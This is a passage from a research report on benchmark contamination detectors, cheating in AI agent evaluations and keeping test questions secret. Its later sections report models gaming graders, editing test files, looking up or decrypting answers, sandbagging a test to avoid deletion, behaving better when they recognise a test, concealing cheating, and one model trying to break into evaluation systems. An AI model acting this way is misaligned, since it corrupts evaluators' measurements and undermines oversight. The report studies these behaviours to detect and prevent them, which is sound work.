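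| Min-K%++ | Grey-box, with the whole vocabulary | No | The wording is unusually predictable, allowing for common words |
| Order test | Grey-box | No | The model trained on the questions in their published order |
| Completion and guessing | Black-box | Yes | The model knows the exact wording |
| CoDeC | Grey-box | No | The model trained on the benchmark or very similar data |
| In-context test on outputs | Black-box, with prefill | In principle, but unreliable on leading models | The model trained on the benchmark or very similar data |
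| Self-Critique | Grey-box | No | The model may have met the problem in reinforcement learning |
| Held-out comparison | Black-box, plus comparable secret questions | Yes | The score on the public questions is inflated |
| Reworded questions | Black-box | Yes | The score depends on familiar wording |

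## Comparing contamination detectors with one another

An institute choosing a detector needs to see how different detectors perform on the same models and texts. Research teams have published several such comparisons since 2024, and their results for the same detector can differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how each team chose its clean cases, the texts that the model had not trained on.

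### Single texts from pre-training data

Detectors that judge one text at a time have the weakest record. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. In most settings the detectors barely beat guessing. The models had trained on a huge dataset only once or twice, so any one text left little trace, and many of the "unseen" texts overlapped with texts the models had trained on. The team attributed detectors' earlier apparent successes to other differences between the seen and unseen texts, such as their dates.

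Min-K% achieved an AUC of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles from before and after the models' training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple classifier that used only the words in those articles, with no access to a model, and identified 94.7% of the "seen" articles at a false positive rate of 5%. Newer articles use different words, so a detector can do well on this test without detecting training, which casts doubt on the Min-K% result.

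Wang and colleagues removed the difference by using copies of the Pythia models saved part-way through training. These copies had trained on the text before that point but not the text after it, and because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups of text were otherwise alike. Classifiers given only the text scored between 0.49 and 0.505, about the same as guessing. The team then ran six detectors, including Min-K%, Min-K%++ and one of its own earlier detectors, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best AUC was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.013, and no detector was significantly better than chance. The models were small and had trained almost entirely on English web text.

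Fine-tuning data is sometimes much easier to detect than pre-training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and tested three of the assumptions behind them. On pre-training data, the AUCs were close to 0.5. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.994 on one dataset used to fine-tune a medical model, but only 0.589 on another dataset used to fine-tune the same model. When the seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas, the result depended mainly on which area's text was more predictable.

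### Whole datasets

Weak evidence from single texts can add up over a whole dataset. Lau and colleagues compared detectors on 11 base models with known training data, giving each dataset one score:

| Detector | Access | AUC | Seen datasets caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Grey-box | 0.961 | 70% |
| In-context test on outputs (the team's own) | Black-box | 0.952 | 89% |
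| Likelihood adjusted for how well the text compresses | Grey-box | 0.759 | 15% |
| Completion | Black-box | 0.732 | – |
| Min-K% | Grey-box | 0.599 | 13% |
| Average likelihood | Grey-box | 0.585 | 12% |

CoDeC has the highest AUC, but at the 5% threshold it catches fewer datasets than the team's own method. The result at the 5% threshold matters more to an institute that has to decide whether to flag a benchmark. But all the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so some of the success may again reflect the texts' age.

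*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* used a harder kind of clean case. Most of its trials tested whether a detector could tell the part of a dataset that a model had trained on from a held-out part of the same dataset. Its authors, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, worked mostly at NASK, a Polish national research institute, and Dubiński and Cygert also helped develop Lau's method.

They tested CoDeC and two forms of "dataset inference". LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood measures and checks whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model than similar texts it has never seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no such texts exist, and has a language model write them. Adding up the paper's results by detector gives these counts of correct outcomes:

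| Test | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Pile, Pythia models | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Public benchmarks, OLMo 2 models | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical benchmarks, medical models | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| Fine-tuning data, Polish models | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

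The counts treat an inconclusive CoDeC score as a failure. They also make detectors that rarely flag anything look better than they are. In the OLMo 2 test, only three of the 18 cases were contaminated, so a detector that labelled every case clean would have got 15 right, more than LLM Dataset Inference or CoDeC did. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 right on the same test by flagging only one case.

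The paper names two causes of failure. One is distribution shift, where the suspect texts and the comparison texts differ for reasons unrelated to training. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged the training questions of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks in all three OLMo 2 models. It compared them with the benchmarks' test questions, which may differ in difficulty or style.

The other cause is that a benchmark contains so little text. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference produced imitations so poor that a classifier could usually tell them from real text without using the model under test. With imitations from a generator trained on nearly the full data, correct outcomes on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 of 32.

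CoDeC failed for a different reason. It flagged every part of the Pile, whether or not the model had trained on it. Its AUC of 0.961 in Lau's comparison is compatible with this result because the unseen datasets there came from elsewhere. CoDeC responds to the kind of data as well as the exact questions. Developers often train openly on a benchmark's official training questions, as OLMo 2's did with GSM8K. An institute can't tell from a high CoDeC score whether a developer followed this legitimate practice or trained on the test.

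### Do detectors agree?

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, COLING 2025) reports the broadest check of agreement between detectors, covering five detectors and eight public benchmarks on GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The detectors were a completion test, Min-K%, the order test, a quiz on which of several wordings is the original, and the team's own quiz on which question comes next in the dataset. The team could run the two grey-box methods, Min-K% and the order test, only on the Llama models.

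The detectors hardly agreed. The team measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank the cases in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The strongest of the ten correlations was 0.32, between Min-K% and the wording quiz, and the other nine lay between −0.20 and 0.10. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the completion test used only ten questions per dataset. The order test used 100, but Oren and colleagues had shown it working mostly on sets of about 1,000.

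Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on known shares of six benchmarks, with worked solutions in place of the original answers. No detector's results followed the known shares. After the model trained on a quarter of GSM8K's training questions, its accuracy on the wording quiz for that set fell from 60% to 37%, although contamination should have raised it. The average Min-K% score shifted by 1.75 on those training questions and by 1.65 on the test questions, which the model had not trained on. Fine-tuning had changed how the model handled this kind of text in general.

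Later tests on models trained to reason step by step were also discouraging. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors on such models with known contamination, and in some conditions nearly all of them did about as well as guessing. Tao and colleagues got similar results when they tested older detectors on models trained with reinforcement learning.

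### Errors in completion tests

Institutes with black-box access are likely to use completion tests. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured the error rates of these tests on seven open-weight models with mathematics problems.

Short endings, many of which are easy to guess from the preceding text, caused most of the flags. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Anand gave the models the first 60% of each problem and had them write the rest. One Qwen2.5 model came close to the original ending on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with 25 or more.

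Anand then used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American school competition, as clean cases. There were no false positives when models were given the first 60% of a problem and flagged only if they reproduced the rest exactly. The false positive rate rose to 8.6% when they were given 80%, partly because AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m+n".

The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that a Qwen mathematics model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. A DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. The newer model may still benefit from what the older one memorised, although Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

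An easy way to reduce false flags is to give the same problems to models from other developers. If those models can also complete a problem, its ending is probably predictable. Counting only the problems that other model families could not complete cut the share flagged for the Qwen2.5 model from 22.6% of all problems to 11.4%. For the other families, at most 1.6% of problems remained flagged.

### How many flags are false

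Suppose an institute checks 100 model-benchmark pairs, of which 20 are contaminated. A detector that catches 80% of contaminated pairs will flag 16 of them. If its false positive rate is 10%, it will also flag 8 of the 80 clean pairs, so a third of its 24 flags will be false. If its false positive rate is 30%, it will flag 24 clean pairs, and most of its 40 flags will be false.

In general, if c is the share of pairs that are contaminated, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

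share of flags that are correct = c × d / (c × d + (1 − c) × f)

The next table applies this to the two imaginary detectors and to two rows of Lau's comparison, again with 20 contaminated pairs in 100.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 80% | 10% | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| Example 2 | 80% | 30% | 16 | 24 | 60% |
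| In-context test on outputs | 89% | 5% | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Min-K% | 13% | 5% | 3 | 4 | 60% |

A low false positive rate therefore does not by itself make a detector's flags reliable, because Min-K% finds so few contaminated datasets that its false flags still outnumber the true ones. Contamination may also be rarer than in this example. If only 5 of the 100 pairs were contaminated, about 70% of the first detector's flags would be false.

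An institute can run a second detector on the flagged pairs. If the second detector had the error rates from the first example and made its mistakes independently, about 13 true flags and one false flag would remain. But two likelihood tests will often be wrong about the same text, because both respond to simple wording. A different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with held-out questions, is a better second check after a likelihood test.

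### When a clean result means little

A detector may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate in advance what a test could find. Let e be the gap between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If a model has trained on a share α of the benchmark, the benchmark's average score shifts by α × e. The standard error of an average over m questions is about 1/√m, so the shift amounts to α × e × √m standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the shift must be about 2.49 standard errors, which gives:

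m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

When e is 0.5, an institute needs about 620 questions to detect that a model has trained on a fifth of a benchmark, and about 2,500 to detect a tenth. If the benchmark has only 200 questions, the test can't reliably detect contamination of less than about 35% of them, so reporting "no evidence of contamination" would be misleading.

Even these numbers are likely too low. Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on nine combinations of model and dataset, and it always gave too few questions, typically about 60% of the number needed. They got better estimates by simulating the planned test on data with known labels.

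### How to run a fair comparison

Several parts of a fair comparison are already established practice, the most basic being to train pairs of models that differ only in contamination. *Hubble* (2025) is a public set of such pairs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The contaminated model's training data includes questions from five benchmarks, each inserted a known number of times. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) treats the clean model's accuracy as the true score. A comparison needs more than one pair, however, because the paper notes that paired models sometimes give different answers even to questions that neither was trained on.

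Shihab and colleagues trained five sets of small models, each with a clean twin. Models trained only on the answers to some questions seemed to respond differently to those questions, but so did their clean twins, so that signal was false. Training on full questions produced a real signal of about 1.0 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.4 for copies with the words shuffled.

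Researchers can also control the stage at which contamination enters. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes continuing the pre-training of existing models with and without test questions in the data, then applying either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This takes far less compute than training from scratch. But the original model's training data may already include a public benchmark, so newly written questions make a better test. Tao and colleagues generated new logic puzzles for this reason.

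The seen and unseen questions should come from a random split of one set, and a classifier that reads only the text should not be able to tell them apart. In six of Shihab and colleagues' early tests, such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.95, so they did not treat those results as evidence of memorisation.

The rest of the design is a proposal, since none of the comparisons described above used it. One institute would train the models and keep the list of contaminated pairs. Teams elsewhere would receive the models under code names, without knowing how many were contaminated or which were twins. They would set their thresholds on a few labelled practice models, submit those thresholds, and only then receive the rest. For each pair they would answer "contaminated", "clean" or "cannot tell". Medical researchers hide labels in a similar way so that hopes for a treatment don't influence the results.

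Three model sizes, three training stages and a clean twin for each contaminated model would require 18 models, or 54 if the organisers train each with three random seeds. Each contaminated model could carry several benchmarks, in different languages and with different numbers of copies. Some models should train on a translated benchmark while the teams receive the original, because *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* and other work suggest that detectors are likely to fail in this case.

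The report should give detection and false positive rates separately for each model size, language, training stage and level of access. Each group needs enough clean cases to estimate its false positive rate. Two false flags in 20 clean cases give a rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%, which is too wide to distinguish the two example detectors above. With eight false flags in 80, the interval narrows to about 5% to 19%. Benchmarks tested on the same model are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

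Organisers should rank detectors only against others with the same access to the model. Ravaut and colleagues already sort detectors this way. The organisers can then compare the best black-box and grey-box detectors to see how much token probabilities help, which an institute would want to know before it asks a developer for them. They should also report the score a detector would get if it never flagged anything.

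### What national institutes could add

Searches of arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, found no comparison of detectors by the Network. The searches did not cover the websites of the Network or its members, so one may have appeared there.

Shihab and colleagues' contaminated twins had 160 million parameters and Hubble's largest have 8 billion, so nobody knows whether the results hold for the leading models. Institutes could contribute computing power, but few could afford to train twins much larger than Hubble's. They could instead ask a developer to add a random half of a set of newly written questions to a real training run, and let the institute's testers try to tell which half the model had seen. In most countries, the developer's participation would be voluntary.

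Safety institutes could also help with access to training data. Researchers keep using Pythia and OLMo because the training data for these models is public. When Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024, none had disclosed its full training data. A government that funds a national language model could make disclosure of the training data to its institute a condition of funding.

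The Network's clearest advantage is its ability to work in many languages. Most comparisons of detectors have used English, with the Polish models as an exception. The people who translated and checked prompts for its joint exercises could also prepare benchmarks for contaminated twins.

An institute also has no detector of its own to promote. Lau's and Tao's teams compared their own new methods with older ones and found the new ones better in important respects. Their results may still be right, and some researchers have reported that their own detectors failed, but an outside test would be more convincing. Institutes are less neutral about models, since US CAISI openly advocates for American interests. Hidden labels would also offer some protection against this bias.

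The main argument against this work is its cost, especially for an institute with a budget as small as US CAISI's. A comparison may also become outdated quickly, as Lau's method failing on leading commercial models suggests. A sensible first step would be to run existing detectors on the Hubble twins with the labels hidden, which requires no new training.

### Would fresh questions make detectors unnecessary?

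If a benchmark's questions are new or secret, a model can't have trained on them, so the institute doesn't need a detector. Because detectors have a poor record, an institute with a limited budget might do better to pay people to write new questions than to test detectors.

Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition, so questions from a new test may not be new to a model. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that fresh benchmarks also need constant upkeep. Secret benchmarks can leak, so an institute that relies on them still needs a way to detect when a model has trained on their questions.

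New questions also cannot settle doubts about old scores. Developers and institutes have published thousands of results on public benchmarks, including some from the Network's joint exercises. To judge whether contamination inflated those results, an institute has to test the models that produced them, and some of those models may no longer be available.

An institute creating a new test to inform a decision should spend its money on fresh questions first. Detectors are more useful for deciding which public scores need a closer look. None is yet reliable enough to certify that a benchmark is clean, and a flag from one detector is not enough to accuse a developer of training on the test.

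## Finding answers that leak during a test

New questions protect a score against training contamination but not against solution contamination, where a model finds the answer during the test. Many agent benchmarks reuse real software bugs or old hacking competitions whose solutions have been published. Answers can also leak without a web search. US CAISI discovered that agents had found an answer to a Cybench task in a configuration file.

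Encrypting a benchmark's answers doesn't always stop a model from reading them. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

In grader gaming, a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by changing a program to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for US CAISI, class both this and solution contamination as cheating, which they define as solving a task in a way that undermines the measurement. The label doesn't depend on what the model understood or whether it broke a stated rule. US CAISI's *Background* to the work explains that it depends on the evaluator's intent, because a score is misleading if the model passed in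 a way the test was not meant to measure.

### US CAISI's review of its own logs

In late 2025, US CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for such cases. It had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that has several language models review each one. According to US CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each suspected case, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. The centre reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

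People checked every successful case in the table below. The tool may have missed others, so the figures are lower bounds. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, they must exploit a known security flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. US CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, which included some private tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model did | Successful cases | Share of all logs |
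|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up a later version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | Caused the effect without using the intended flaw | At least five models | 4.8% |

Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models examined for guessing on Cybench guessed at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test files in some runs. The edits did not raise their scores, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

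### What a few cases do to a score

If o4-mini had passed 300 of the 498 tasks, its score would have been 60.2%, or 59.2% with the five cases counted as failures. The standard error of such a score is about 2.2 points, so few conclusions would change. Unlike random error, though, cheating can only raise a score, and a larger benchmark doesn't remove that bias. The 0.2% in the table also understates the effect on o4-mini because it averages five models, four of which had no such cases.

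Loopholes can inflate scores more on small benchmarks because each task counts for more. CVE-Bench has 15 tasks, each worth 6.7 points, and several models found the same loopholes in at least three of them. A model that used the loopholes in three tasks on every run could gain up to 20 points. On Cybench, GPT-5's three cases would add 7.5 points if it had one run per task, but less than one point if it had ten runs per task. The number of runs varied between models, so US CAISI's counts alone don't show how much GPT-5 gained.

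These are upper limits on the gain from the known cases, since a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway.

### Newer models cheat more often

The models in that review date from 2024 and 2025, and audits of newer ones have found much higher rates. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers five models on cyber tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, including failed attempts. UK AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating that has inflated them.

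*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

Kouremetis compares this with the 0.3% that US CAISI found on Cybench. The two figures are not directly comparable because the headline 37.1% is a share of passes, while the 0.3% is a share of all logs. Cheated passes make up 15.4% of all runs in the newer study, still about fifty times US CAISI's figure. Newer models are more capable agents, but differences in the tasks, the tools and the definition of cheating may explain part of the gap.

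The latest models differ widely in how often they cheat on tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December test by the safety company Gray Swan, which repeated 25 scenarios five times each. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test is designed to measure this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary benchmarks, but they suggest that uncorrected scores could favour some developers' models over others.

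### Restricting the network and cleaning the environment

Before a test, an institute should decide which websites the agents may reach. US CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets out the centre's new rules, under which coding tests run fully offline. In cyber tests, agents may install software packages and visit a list of approved sites, because security experts also look things up while they work. The centre had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned this only by reading their transcripts.

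Some tests require the agent to look things up, so a complete ban on doing so would spoil them. For these tests, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should date each task and log every source the agent retrieves. An institute can also run a test with and without access to a suspect site. When Scale AI, a private evaluator, blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help.

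Safety is another reason to restrict the network. In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Next, the testers remove anything that reveals a solution, such as configuration files and project histories that contain the later fix. They should also stop agents from editing files used in scoring, and add some checks the agent can't see. This work is easy to leave unfinished. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found models still copying the official fix from the project history in SWE-bench Verified, months after users had reported the problem. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the answer was often written in the code that draws the chart.

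Proving that every task is solvable also helps here. UK AISI's most extreme case of attempted cheating came from a task that a set-up error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

The prompt should state all the rules that the testers intend to enforce, and no others. US CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up any further details of the flaw, although the centre thought it reasonable for agents to download the program's source code. The new prompt allows the download and warns that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. Clear rules reduce cheating but do not end it. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt lowered the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some runs by cheating. Four models cheated more when warned, though chance could explain the increase because each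 had only 23 runs per prompt.

### Scanning the transcripts and checking the scanner

Reading a random sample of transcripts is enough to find common faults. If a share r of transcripts contains a fault and the reader notices it with probability s, the number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r × s)

A reader who notices 80% of cases must read about 75 transcripts, as Mohl and colleagues recommend, to be likely to find a fault that occurs in 5% of them. If the fault occurs in only 0.2% of transcripts, like o4-mini's on SWE-bench Verified, the same reader must read about 1,900. An institute that wants to find rare cases therefore has to scan every transcript by machine.

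UK AISI and US CAISI staff wrote a guide to this with researchers at METR, Princeton and elsewhere. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise evaluators to:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some transcripts, including successful runs that were suspiciously short.
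4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, which may be a keyword search or a language model with a scoring guide.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to close a loophole or compare models.

In their worked example, the team looked for refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of them, so the team built a scanner from a language model. On 400 human-labelled samples, the scanner distinguished refusals from other behaviour with an F1 score of 0.998.

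Leaked answers are harder to spot. Mohl and colleagues, who include UK AISI staff, tested scanners for them on 1,081 transcripts, 333 of which people checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% of the cases people had confirmed and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean transcripts. Counting a transcript as flagged if either Sonnet or GPT-5.4 flagged it raised the catch rate to 75% and the false positive rate to 20%.

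Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a leaked answer. Sonnet alone would catch about 8 of them and flag 49 clean ones. The combined scanner would catch 15 and flag 196 clean ones, so people would have to read 211 transcripts instead of 57. The extra reading is worth the time when a missed case could change the conclusion. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that reading transcripts and updating its scoring guide took about one person-day per batch.

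People also need to check some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and people confirm leaks in 20 of 25 sampled flagged transcripts but also find a leak in 1 of 25 sampled unflagged ones. Those rates would imply 80 leaks among the flagged transcripts and 36 among the other 900, so the scanner would have caught only about 69% of them. But one leak in a sample of 25 is consistent with anywhere from about 6 to 176 missed cases, so the institute should read more unflagged transcripts before it relies on the catch rate.

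Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scanner's verdicts from the people who label transcripts. Mohl's graders saw the verdicts, which may have made the scanners look better than they are. The institute should also repeat the check whenever it changes the scanner's language model.

A scanner has to examine a model's actions as well as what it writes about them. When UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of cheating cases.

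### Raw and corrected scores

After confirming the cases, the institute has to decide what to do with them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) proposes recording separately whether a shortcut existed, how far the run used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. For example, if an agent tried to edit the tests but then fixed the bug properly, its pass is still valid.

If a run's score is misleading, the institute can count the run as a success, drop it or count it as a failure. The choice has little effect when such runs are rare, but it can decide the result when they are common. METR (2026) faced this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

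| Treatment of cheated runs | 300 of 498 passes, 5 cheated | Kouremetis, ordinary prompt | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60.2% | 41.5% | Over 270 hours |
| Drop | 59.8% | 30.9% | 71 hours |
| Count as failures | 59.2% | 26.1% | 11.3 hours |

In the first two columns, "drop" removes only passes obtained by cheating. METR dropped all cheating attempts, which left no data on several of the longest tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

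Dropping runs in which a model cheated is risky because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, leaving a set of tasks that is too easy. METR's standard method is to count those runs as failures, but this can understate a model's ability because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, a serious drawback in a test for dangerous capabilities. It is better to close the loophole and run the test again.

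When there is no time for that, the institute should publish both the raw score and a corrected score that counts cheated runs as failures, along with the number of cheated runs and how it found them. The corrected score is the better one to emphasize in a claim about ability, but it depends on the scanner and on human judgement. Two institutes could start from identical runs and publish different corrected scores, and readers would need the raw scores to see that the difference came from the review.

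### Models that recognise a test

Recognising a test can distort a model's score even if no answer leaks. It can lower a capability score, as in an experiment O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*. OpenAI's o3 worked out the answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it, after reading a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. Recognition can also make a model look more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, but it is a reason for caution about the 4.1% that InternetUA (2026) reports for Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's test.

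Transcripts are a poor guide to how often models recognise tests. O'Brien cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A scanner that searched for disclosed awareness would have found fewer cases in the newer model, even though that model was better at recognising tests.

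## Keeping test questions secret from model developers

Even if an institute keeps a benchmark off the web, its first test of a closed model through the developer's programming interface sends the questions to the developer's servers as plain text. They could then end up in the next model's training data. Open-weight models don't pose this problem, because the institute can run them on its own computers. The developer of a closed model could give the institute the weights, but a copy would be very valuable to a competitor or a thief. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

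Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

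To test a model that runs on the developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions to those servers. This has already limited what evaluators test. Evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, because running the fully held-out set through OpenAI's interface would have exposed those questions. Questions that test for cyberattack or weapons capabilities may also contain dangerous information, so a leak would matter even if nobody trained a model on them.

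Institutes have four main ways to protect their questions and can combine them. One uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

| Method | Main costs | Who can see the questions | Whom the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and no-logging promise | Legal work | The developer's systems | The evaluator trusts the developer |
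| Held-out set | Writing many more questions than the public gets | The body that keeps them, and a closed model's developer once testing starts | The evaluator trusts that body and, for closed models, the developer |
| Sequestered testing by a public body | A secure facility and its staff | The public body and whoever supplied the questions | Both sides trust the public body |
| Secure hardware | Special servers, code review and legal agreements | Only the evaluator, if the set-up is sound | Both sides trust the chip makers, the software and whoever verifies it |

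Contracts are the established way to keep test questions secret when evaluating closed models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential at Google. That may be true, but an evaluator can't check whether a server kept a copy, and an engineer could save one by accident while fixing a fault. Enforcing the contract would also be hard, because current contamination detectors rarely provide proof of a leak. An institute could make a leak easier to prove by giving each developer a few unique decoy questions containing invented facts. If a later model reproduced those facts, the institute would have strong evidence of a leak and of its source.

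### How much of a benchmark to hold back

In July 2026, Canadian AISI proposed that evaluators release only part of each benchmark. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute's post published by its host ministry, ISED, argues that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, are well placed to keep the unreleased part and test models on it. That part would serve as a control and provide at least one uncontaminated measurement.

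The institute calls how many questions to withhold "an open question". It argues that developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training, so the risk falls substantially only if a large share is withheld. The MuSR experiment described earlier supports this concern, because training on half of that benchmark raised scores on the other half just as much.

There is also a statistical reason to withhold most of the questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly. The table shows the 95% margins of error for three ways of dividing the benchmark.

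| Questions withheld | Margin of the held-out score | Margin of the gap between public and held-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±6.2 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±5.0 points |
| 800 | ±2.8 points | ±6.2 points |

Splitting a test evenly between released and withheld questions is best for measuring the gap between the two scores. With 1,000 questions, withholding 800 measures the gap as well as withholding 200, and it halves the margin of error on the withheld score. An institute that mainly wants a score it can trust should therefore release only a small part of the test.

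MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, took roughly this approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark. It released 1,200 demonstration prompts, about 5% of the more than 24,000 in the benchmark. Other teams can use them to check their software and see what the prompts look like, but a developer could also use them to write imitations.

The Canadian proposal protects questions from being copied across the web, but not from the developer of a closed model, who receives them as soon as an institute runs the test through an ordinary interface. For such models, whoever keeps the questions also needs a contract or a secure place to run the test.

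### NIST's sequestered tests

A public body can receive both the test questions and the model, so that neither owner has to show theirs to the other. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE as part of a portfolio of evaluations that the Information Technology Laboratory manages, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The division is separate from US CAISI, so AITE is not evidence of how well US CAISI does its work.

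The programme tests models on "blind" data, which their developers have not seen. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part:

- Data providers contribute an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. In return they learn how leading models do on their own problem, without having to run the tests.
- Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and measures.

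NIST plans to publish each eligible model's name and scores on a leaderboard, with margins of uncertainty.

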